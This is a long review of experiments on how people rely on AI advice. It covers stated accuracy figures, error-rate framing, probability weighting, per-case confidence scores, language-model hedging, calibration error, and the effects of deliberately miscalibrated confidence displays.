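In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students attempted visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students read that the AI's historical accuracy was about 76%. They got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, which is 26 points below the AI's stated accuracy. At first glance, this gap suggests strong underreliance.

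Most of that gap is probably not underreliance. The 76% was a rough blend of two models' results, 87.9% for one on its usual test data and 62.5% for the other on 16 puzzles. Each half of the session also ended once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, so disagreements had a disproportionate influence. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements Cohen's team analysed and wrong in 98. If the students had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have been right 52% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% they achieved.

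Although the students all saw the same 76% figure, they adopted the AI's answer in 82% of disagreements when they were least confident in their own answer and in 36% when they were most confident. This pattern is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy, but it also means that a student who is confident and wrong will tend to keep the wrong answer, whatever figure is displayed. The experiment had no group that didn't see the figure, so it can't show what effect the figure had.

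If people overrate themselves, showing them the AI's results next to their own ought to help. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, using a game about running a bread shop. Their analysis covered 609 online workers, who decided each simulated day how many loaves to order before knowing how many customers would come. For 30 rounds, most of them made a first estimate, then saw an AI's recommendation and could either adopt it or keep their own number. One group could also see the AI's cumulative profit beside their own.

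Only 52 of the 609 players earned more than the AI, and players could have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. Players who saw the running comparison reported more trust in the AI than those who had the same AI without the comparison (4.84 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale). But they adopted its recommendations only slightly more often, in 48.2% of rounds against 45.2%, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

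The comparison changed what people said about the AI more than what they did with it. But Altintas's team recruited the comparison group four months after the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The running total may have helped less than the feedback screen in the speed-dating experiment apparently did because the bread shop players could also see each day's outcome. When demand varied a lot, the best order often looked wrong by evening, and players used the AI less and less as the rounds went on. Altintas's team think players judged the AI by whether it had predicted that day's demand, although its purpose was to maximise profit over time. If so, frequent apparent mistakes would have counted against the AI even when its running total was good.

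### When the decision has to be justified

A stated accuracy may also work differently when people expect to defend their decision to someone else. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, were interested in managers, who sometimes estimate a value to act on it and sometimes to report it to outsiders. Their 410 participants were online workers, not managers, and were asked to imagine that they owned a house.

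Half the participants were valuing the house to decide whether to sell it, and half to report its value on a loan application. After making an estimate, each got advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's past valuations had been within $5,000 of the sale price. The table shows the average weight of advice (1 means full adoption).

| Adviser and purpose | No accuracy given | 90% accuracy stated |
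|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, selling | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Human, reporting | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Showing the performance figure increased reliance on the algorithm when people were deciding whether to sell, but not when they were filling in the loan application. It increased reliance on the human adviser in both settings.

Aghazadeh's team attribute this to accountability. Someone who expects a loan officer to question the estimate will examine the adviser more critically and notice that 90% accuracy also means being wrong one time in ten. Since people tend to forgive errors less readily in algorithms than in humans, the figure doesn't increase the weight they give the algorithm. But people in the reporting condition already gave the algorithm a lot of weight without any figure, perhaps because it seemed objective, so the figure had less room to increase it.

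The evidence for the contrast is also fairly weak. Within the algorithm groups, the difference between the figure's effects on selling and on reporting was only marginally significant (p = 0.06, one-tailed). The loan application did not create much pressure either, since people rated their concern about justifying themselves at 3.82 out of seven, compared with 3.44 for those thinking of selling. The advice was always 6% below the person's own first estimate, so there was no correct answer to show whether people relied on it too much or too little.

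A pilot for this experiment found no difference in the weight people gave to advice with stated accuracies of 90% and 99%. Similarly, in the speed-dating experiment, stated accuracies of 90% and 95% had much the same effect. Yet an adviser that is right 99% of the time makes a tenth as many errors as one that is right 90% of the time. For many decisions, that difference matters far more than the difference between 70% and 90%.

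### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

An accuracy of 80% is the same as an error rate of 20%, but people don't always respond to the two descriptions in the same way, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. In a classic medical example, people rated a treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate.

The results for automated advice are mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Lacson and colleagues (2005) had people look for a target letter among other letters with help from an automated aid, and found that use of the aid depended on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) compared "80% accuracy", "a 20% error rate" and no figure. In one version, people chose items that would help them survive in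 a desert. People who saw either figure trusted the AI less and accepted its recommendations less often than people who saw none, and the two descriptions did not differ in their effects.

A developer who displays "80% accurate" might hope for the opposite effect. The result also differs from the speed-dating experiment, in which no displayed figure made people rely on the AI noticeably less than they did without one. One possible reason is that people compare the figure with how accurate they already expected the AI to be. If they assume that it is nearly always right, "80%" lowers their opinion of it. If they assume that it is mediocre at predicting romance, "90%" raises their opinion and "60%" is about what they expected.

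Vicente and Matute then tested the effect of wording by asking 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease from tissue images, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each image "positive" or "negative". One group had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third had read nothing about its accuracy.

The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 images, and in all ten, 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. Its real accuracy was therefore 83%, which the researchers rounded to 80%. The students had practised the rule and could see the cells, so they had a fair chance of catching these errors. The main measure was how often the students got these ten images wrong, which makes this one of the few experiments on stated accuracy that directly measure whether people override bad advice.

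Vicente and Matute analyzed the ten bad recommendations in two blocks of five. In the first block, the groups did not differ. In the second, students shown no figure followed the bad advice more often than in the first, while the other two groups stayed about the same. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group shown no figure (p = 0.022), but the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from it (p = 0.262).

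The experiment supports telling people that the AI makes mistakes over telling them nothing, but it doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". Although the paper's abstract reports that emphasising errors helped more than emphasising accuracy, the direct comparison between the two wordings found essentially no difference (p = 0.997). One wording can differ significantly from no information while the other narrowly fails to, without the two wordings differing from each other.

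The figure may have helped more by reminding students to look at the cells than by informing them of the error rate. At the end, the students who had seen no figure guessed that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closest to the true 17%. Those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. Yet the students who had seen no figure followed more of the AI's bad advice in the second block.

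In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased, with no percentage, also made students less likely to adopt the AI's mistaken pattern. In their third experiment, though, students who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than students who had no AI. The main measure counts only the images where the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from it whether warned students also rejected more of the AI's correct advice.

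### How much a percentage counts

Another possibility is that people understand a stated accuracy but don't give it full weight. Kamada and colleagues (2026) found that people undervalue high stated accuracies and overvalue low ones.

Economists describe this kind of distortion with a weighting function, which converts a stated probability p into the weight w(p) that it gets in a person's decision. A well-known version comes from Tversky and Kahneman's work on gambling in 1992:

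w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people weight every probability exactly as stated. If γ is below 1, the curve flattens in the middle, and people underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of about 0.61 for gambles that people could win.

| Stated probability | Weight in the decision (γ = 0.61) |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.47 |
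| 70% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.91 |

These weights illustrate the general shape and are not estimates for AI advice. If the engineer weighted the AI's stated accuracy in a similar way, a figure of 90% would influence her about as much as 71% should. She would override the AI too often even if she judged her own skill accurately. A count of overrides therefore could not distinguish underweighting the AI's accuracy from overconfidence in her own skill, since both would lead her to override too often.

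At low probabilities, the distortion could make people act too readily. In the factory-wide screening, only 8% of alarms were real, just under the engineer's 9% threshold for stopping a pump. If she treated 8% as 17%, she would stop pumps she should leave running.

The curve fits the experiments only in part. It can explain why people are less persuaded by a 95% accurate model than they should be. But it is steep near 100%, so moving from 90% to 99% should matter more than moving from 70% to 90%, and the house-price pilot found no difference between 90% and 99%. Kamada's tasks were also choices about money, and someone deciding whether to accept a gamble has little besides the odds to go on. A radiologist considering an AI's flag also has the scan and her own opinion of it.

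### From online workers to professionals

Nearly all of these participants were online workers or students, and Yin's team warn that their results may not hold for experts or for life-and-death decisions. The direction of the effect probably does carry over. It would be strange if a professional ignored whether an AI was 60% or 95% accurate, and Yin's team found no general differences by age, gender or education. But both the actual and the desirable size of the effect could be quite different.

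Part of the reason is skill, since almost every worker in the speed-dating study was less accurate than the model and most would have done better by overriding less. An experienced radiologist may be as accurate as the software or may notice different things, so a figure that makes her more deferential could lead her to accept some recommendations she would have been right to override. She may also have better grounds for her confidence than a student has on an unfamiliar puzzle, but that has to be tested by studying how clinicians respond to displayed accuracy.

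The stakes are different too. A wrong answer about a speed date lost a worker ten cents at most, and the diseases that students judged were invented, so their mistakes harmed no patients. None of these experiments made missing a danger much worse for someone else than raising a false alarm. When that is the case, a professional should sometimes override advice that is probably right. Professionals also answer for their decisions to patients, employers and courts, and the house-price experiment gives at least weak evidence that this accountability can weaken the effect of a stated accuracy.

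A third difference is how long people use the software. The speed-dating workers used the model for 40 predictions in one sitting, while a radiologist may use the same software for years. After 1,000 cases with known outcomes, she could estimate its accuracy in her own hospital to within about two percentage points, and the developer's figure should hardly matter. But if she dismisses a flag and nobody follows it up, she may never learn whether there was a nodule, and the 90% on the screen could remain her main evidence about the software for as long as she uses it.

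## Does a confidence score for each case help more than an overall rate?

A confidence score for each case could give the radiologist a reason to treat one flag differently from the next, which the overall 90% rate on her screen can't do. In most experiments, people follow an AI more readily when its score is high, but their decisions improve only a little, if at all. This is either because the scores don't distinguish enough of the AI's errors from its correct answers or because people struggle with the same cases as the AI.

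A confidence score for each pump could help the engineer choose which ones to judge herself. Her AI is right on 90% of pumps and she is right on 80%, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should never override it. Suppose the screen also displays a calibrated score for each pump, which is 98% on 75 of every 100 pumps and 66% on the other 25. The average is still 90%. But if she is right on 80% of the lower-scoring pumps too, she is more accurate than the AI on those. She would get 93.5% right overall by judging them herself and leaving the rest to the AI.

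The gain disappears if the doubtful pumps are also hard for her. If she is right on only 60% of them, deciding them herself would lower overall accuracy to 88.5%, so she would do better to ignore the score and follow the AI on every pump.

The score also has to separate right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The pump scores have an AUC of 0.83.

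That is near the top of the range for language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's illustration, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers could mean discarding more than half of the correct ones. Someone who overrode an AI on its score alone would face much the same trade-off.

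### Following the score without deciding better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports the best-known experiment, in which 72 online workers guessed from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers made their own guess before getting help from an AI. In some groups, this help included a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI would be right.

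Workers switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence score was high, as designers hope, but their final decisions were no more accurate than without the scores. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI about 75%, and both tended to be wrong on the same cases. Workers could tell from a low score that the AI might be wrong, but they had no better answer to put in its place.

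The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. The explanation is still plausible, because the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled show the same overlap between human and AI errors.

Scores can also help with one AI and do harm with another. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 online workers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". Each worker got advice from one of three image classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Half the workers saw only the classifier's top choice. The others saw all its choices, shaded darker green where it was more confident.

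The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would gain about three percentage points with the best classifier and lose about six with the worst. The display had no clear effect with the middle classifier.

Workers with the best classifier switched their answers less often when they could see its confidence, yet became more accurate, so they were probably ignoring its low-confidence suggestions. Workers with the worst classifier switched more often. Tejeda Lemus's team suspect that its confidence scores misled people because they were the least well calibrated. Another possible reason is that the display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which gave people more alternatives to switch to.

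Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's ranked list of labels. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label.

| | Without probabilities | With probabilities | AI's first choice |
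|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 52% right | 57% right | 59% right |
| Plants | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant, and so was the improvement on plants, which participants knew less about, but the improvement on animals was not. This doesn't show that people used the probabilities to find the AI's errors. They were right on only 36% of images on their own, so they could have improved just by choosing the AI's first label more often. A convincing overall accuracy figure might have had the same effect, but no group saw one.

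### Confidence and stated accuracy together

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared the two kinds of figure directly. They gave the speed-dating task to 1,224 online workers, who saw a stated accuracy and a confidence score with every prediction. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Some workers saw only confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and the others saw only scores between 80% and 100%. After 20 dates, the workers learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. These three splits made eight groups.

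The table gives the effect of the higher figure in each split, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The first-half results are for the four groups whose model was right 55% of the time.

| Higher figure | Belief that predictions were right, first half | Switching, first half | Belief, second half | Switching, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.72 | 0.15 (could be zero) | 0.56 | None detected |
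| Stated accuracy | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy | Not yet known | Not yet known | 0.45 | 0.75 |

In the first half, high confidence scores raised people's estimates of the model's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points but had no reliable effect on switching. Stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised those estimates by 2.7 points and switching by 5.5 points.

That contrast is weak evidence of a difference before feedback, because the two effects on switching were almost the same size, and one narrowly reached statistical significance while the other narrowly missed it. The evidence is stronger in the second half, when the stated accuracy still affected switching and the confidence score apparently didn't. By then, the observed accuracy had a much larger effect than either.

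Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. The large effect on belief may partly come from how it was measured. Workers read a confidence score between 0 and 1 and then rated the prediction on the same scale, so many may have started from the score they had just seen.

No worker in the experiment saw both high and low scores, so it could only show whether people follow a generally confident model more than a generally unconfident one. A radiologist with a confidence display needs to follow the same system more on some scans than on others, which the experiment did not test.

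Many of the workers also had good reason to ignore the scores. Only one of the four real models in the study had a strong correlation between its confidence and its correctness on the 40 dates (0.64, against 0.18 to 0.28 for the others). In half the groups, the feedback contradicted the scores. Some workers had seen only scores of 80% or higher from a model that turned out to be right 55% of the time, while others had seen only scores of 80% or lower from one that was right 95% of the time.

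### Do people pay attention to the scores?

Some people follow bad advice even when the display shows low confidence. In Suresh, Lao and Liccardi's *Misplaced Trust* (2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and told similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars. For some of the wrong animal recommendations, the system gave both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities, so its recommendation was close to a guess. People still followed wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right on their own. Short videos about the system and its predictions made people follow both right and wrong recommendations more often.

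Experts may have better reasons to disregard a score. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament with 16 AI agents. The agents were built on models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a human team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before choosing its final answer.

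Confidence was a poor predictor of whether teams changed their answers. When they did, they cited confidence as the reason only 2.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI agents and 35.0% for their own knowledge. When they relied on confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time. For example, when asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

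Different people had built the agents, so a confidence score of 93% from one didn't mean the same as 93% from another. Teams did well without relying on the scores. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. But the study was observational and can't isolate the effect of the score, because agents with high confidence may also have written more persuasive explanations.

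People can learn to use an informative confidence score if they quickly find out whether the AI was right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people and an AI that supposedly judged which colour had more moving dots. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants had only the score to go by when they guessed whether the AI was right. With ordinary scores, the accuracy of their guesses rose from 62% in the first ten of 50 trials to 86% in the last ten.

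Participants learned about as well from scores that were consistently too high or too low. But when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of them failed to learn the pattern. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the scores separated right from wrong almost perfectly (their AUC works out at over 0.99) and feedback followed every trial. A radiologist would have scores that separate the two less well, and might wait months for feedback.

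Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009) describes an older experiment in which people used accurate confidence scores, but less than they should have. The 41 students looked for an enemy target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present, and these percentages matched how often there was one.

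With the clearer images, students reported a target in 8.2 of 24 images at 25% confidence and 18.4 of 24 at 75%. They also wrongly reported a target in more of the images without one, from 26% at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, but some increase is appropriate. When a target is more likely, people should need less evidence to report one, so they will raise more false alarms on images without one.

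The published averages imply that students were right on about 70% of images at both 25% and 75% confidence. They would have been right on 75% if they had ignored the image and always chosen the more likely answer. The score had a large effect on their answers, but they should have relied on it more.

### When a language model says "I'm not sure"

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and the smaller version of GPT-4o for trivia. Newer models have since replaced all three. In total, 301 people read the models' answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

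The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw only the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right.

In a second set of experiments, the answers began with wording such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the team looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy.

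Yet their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, apparently because, as in Zhang's experiment, knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help much when they couldn't think of a better one. When people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine. Because the search engine was fictional, the experiment tested the wording of uncertainty, not how well a particular model recognises its own errors. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system, which reduced overreliance and made their answers more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

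The improvement may depend on the questions, since many people know something about everyday medicine but few could correct a model on a professional exam. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a later study in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. If people reject more right answers along with the wrong ones, hedging has the same limitation as an overall accuracy figure.

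Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this reliance for answers introduced by various phrases.

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

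The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so some differences between similar phrases may be due to chance. But people clearly respond to the wording, which is a problem if models choose their words badly. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier work that found models answering in English were less accurate when they sounded certain.

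Another option is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested this in a large experiment. Marks on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect its errors. Marks on the relationships between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Users may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, even though checking could lead someone without the relevant knowledge to a better answer.

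Showing sources seems more promising. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people quite different chances to benefit from a score.

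| Experiment | Scores each person saw | Own answer first? | Effect on following the AI | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Varied by case | Yes | More when confidence was high | None detected |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | All low or all high | Yes | No reliable effect | Not reported |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | Varied by case | Yes | Depended on the classifier | Better with the best classifier, worse with the worst |
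| Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues | Varied by case | Yes | Not reported | Up five points, but still below the AI |
| Spain and Bliss | 25%, 50% or 75% | No | Much more when confidence was high | No comparison with an aid without scores |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Three levels, in words | No | Higher estimates when the wording was confident | None detected |

Differences in the range of scores shown probably explain much of the disagreement among studies about whether people follow them. People who saw high and low scores side by side usually responded to the difference. The workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's study saw only one part of the range, and they also had two accuracy figures to consider.

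People may also respond less to a confidence score when they have already committed to an answer. Workers who make their own prediction first have an answer to defend, and Rechkemmer and Yin point out that they may judge the model by how often it agrees with them. The students looking for targets saw the aid's confidence before they answered, and it affected them strongly. But no experiment here varied only whether people answered before or after seeing the confidence, so this remains a guess.

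Whether accuracy improves depends more on people's skill and the difficulty of the task. If people perform near chance, a low score can't help them much, and they should mostly follow the AI. The score can be very useful when people find the low-confidence cases easy, but most of these experiments recruited people with no special knowledge of the task.

The experiments also mostly measured accuracy, but a score can be more useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the engineer should shut down a pump whenever the chance of danger is above about 9%. Without scores, she should therefore shut down every pump that the AI labels "safe" and she judges dangerous. With the scores from the earlier example, and the same assumptions about her own accuracy, she could leave such a pump running at a score of 98%, because the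 chance of danger is 7.5%. At a score of 66%, she should shut down even a pump that she and the AI both think is safe, because the chance of danger is still 11%.

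## What happens when the displayed figure is wrong?

The engineer's rule works only if the AI's confidence scores match how often it is right. Suppose the pumps it labels "safe" with 98% confidence are safe only 90% of the time. When she objects to one of those labels, the chance that the pump is dangerous is then 31% rather than 7.5%, and leaving it running is a serious mistake.

A displayed figure can mislead in three ways. A confidence score may not match how often the AI is right, as here. A test accuracy may be correct for the test data but higher than the system's accuracy where people use it. Or a figure may have been right once but now be out of date. For example, if the radiologist's hospital starts scanning healthier people and the share with a nodule falls from 5% to 2%, the chance that a flag is correct falls from 32% to 16%, even though the software hasn't changed.

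### Measuring calibration error

To check confidence scores against results, researchers sort a system's outputs into bands by confidence. In each band, they compare the average score with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each band counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over all bands of (outputs in the band / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

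Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented outputs.

| Average confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points | 0.2 × 15 = 3 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 0 points | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 95% | 500 | 445 | 89% | 6 points | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| **All: 83.5%** | **1,000** | **835** | **83.5%** | | **6 points** |

The system is underconfident about its weakest outputs and overconfident about its strongest. Its average confidence still equals its accuracy, so comparing only those two numbers would not reveal the problem. Outputs scored at 95% are wrong 11% of the time. That is a six-point error, but a person who relies on high scores will encounter more than twice as many wrong outputs as the scores imply.

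Even a system with no gap in any band can be badly calibrated for some kinds of case. Suppose 1,000 findings have a score of 90%, and 900 of them are right. 800 of the findings come from patients with otherwise healthy lungs, and 752 of those are right. The other 200 come from patients with scarred lungs, and only 148 are right. The score should have been 94% for the healthy lungs and 74% for the scarred ones, and a radiologist at a lung disease clinic would mostly see the scarred ones.

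A stricter standard called multicalibration requires scores to match results within many overlapping groups, not just across all cases. The developer still has to choose the groups and find enough cases in each.

### Do people notice?

A ten-point error in an AI's average confidence score is enough to change people's decisions, and most people don't notice the error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 online workers whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in all three groups of workers, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. The workers never found out which answers were right.

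In a second experiment, another 126 people received more information while practising on ten photographs. Each person read that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end saw the AI's accuracy and their own. The published rates imply the following averages for each person's 30 test photographs.

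| AI's average confidence | Extra information? | Switch fraction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 40% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | No | 57% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 70% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 45% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | Yes | 59% | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
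| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46% | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Without the extra information, both kinds of error cut the benefit of the AI's advice by about 40%. People with the underconfident AI rejected good advice, while those with the overconfident AI gave up more of their own correct answers. Only 29% of the first group and 26% of the second identified the fault from three descriptions, which is no better than guessing. Most thought the scores were about right.

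Even after being told what the fault was, only about three quarters of people identified it. Those with the overconfident AI then gave up half as many of their right answers, but they also corrected fewer of their wrong ones, and their accuracy barely changed. Those who learned that their AI was underconfident should have followed it more, but they did not reliably do so. Both groups also trusted the AI's predictions less than people who weren't told about the fault, although the predictions were just as accurate.

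People seem to have treated a fault in the scores as a fault in the AI. The warning's wording may have encouraged this, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the warning and the feedback. Still, halving the number of right answers given up would be a large improvement wherever giving up a right answer is much worse than keeping a wrong one.

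Li and colleagues call an AI "well calibrated" if its average confidence matches its accuracy, a weak test that the invented system above would pass. They set the confidence scores in advance, within 15 points of each group's average, so the groups may also have differed in how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Such a difference might explain why people with the overconfident AI switched more often than people with the well-calibrated AI but corrected no more of their mistakes.

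### When a false score helps

If people give a good AI's advice too little weight, exaggerating the AI's confidence could help correct this. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, and people knew this.

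People changed their answer, or their confidence in it, only about half the time after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli's team used the responses of 246 people to build a model that predicts whether someone will react to a piece of advice and by how much. They then looked for the distortion of the scores that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. It had the form

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β)),

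where L is the log-odds of the original confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)). Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the score alone, and a larger β raises every score. If both are 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The best distortion had a large β, apparently because people tended to ignore advice that looked unsure.

New participants who saw the distorted scores improved more on nearly all the tasks than those who saw the original scores. In a further test in the UK, the distortion raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The advice was 90% accurate on paintings and 87% on cities, while people alone were 64% and 71% accurate.

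That gap probably explains most of the conflict with Li's result. Li's AI was right 70% of the time and people alone were right 65% of the time, so people had much less to gain from deferring to it more often.

The display can misinform people, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. The harm is easiest to see when one mistake does more harm than the other. At a true score of 66%, the engineer should stop even a pump that she and the AI both think is safe. With α and β both at 1, her screen would show 84%, so she would calculate a chance of danger of about 5% and let the pump run. The designers could choose a distortion that takes into account how harmful each mistake is, but they would then be making part of her decision without telling her.

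The exaggeration may also stop working once people discover it. Vodrahalli's participants had little chance to do so because they got no feedback on individual answers. In Li's study, people who were told that the AI was overconfident discounted all of its advice. Vodrahalli's study also included no experts, who have more to lose if they defer to the AI more.

Understating an AI's confidence can also help people calibrate their own. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, first practising with an AI that was 94% accurate and then working without it. During practice, some saw calibrated confidence scores, others saw scores that were too cautious, and the rest saw only the AI's answers. Only those who saw the cautious scores became better calibrated, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers.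 All three groups became about three points more accurate. People's own confidence affects when they override an AI, so better calibration could matter for later decisions, but the experiment did not test overrides.

### Does correcting the scores change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the same models. In one task, 150 online workers saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 workers played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

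Calibrating the displayed probabilities alone had no measurable effect on trust or on how closely people's actions followed the predictions. Actions followed the predictions more closely when the display also corrected for the way people weight probabilities, using the curve from Tversky and Kahneman's work. For example, if people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the correction displays a true 80% as 90%.

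The correlation Nizri and colleagues measured between predictions and actions is a weak test of whether calibration matters. It shows whether people become more cautious as the predicted chance of rain rises, but not whether they cancel at the right point. If every prediction is too high, people can follow the predictions perfectly and still cancel too often.

Another approach is to fit the AI's confidence to the user's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez do this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) because even a calibrated score can mislead someone who sensibly trusts high scores more than low ones.

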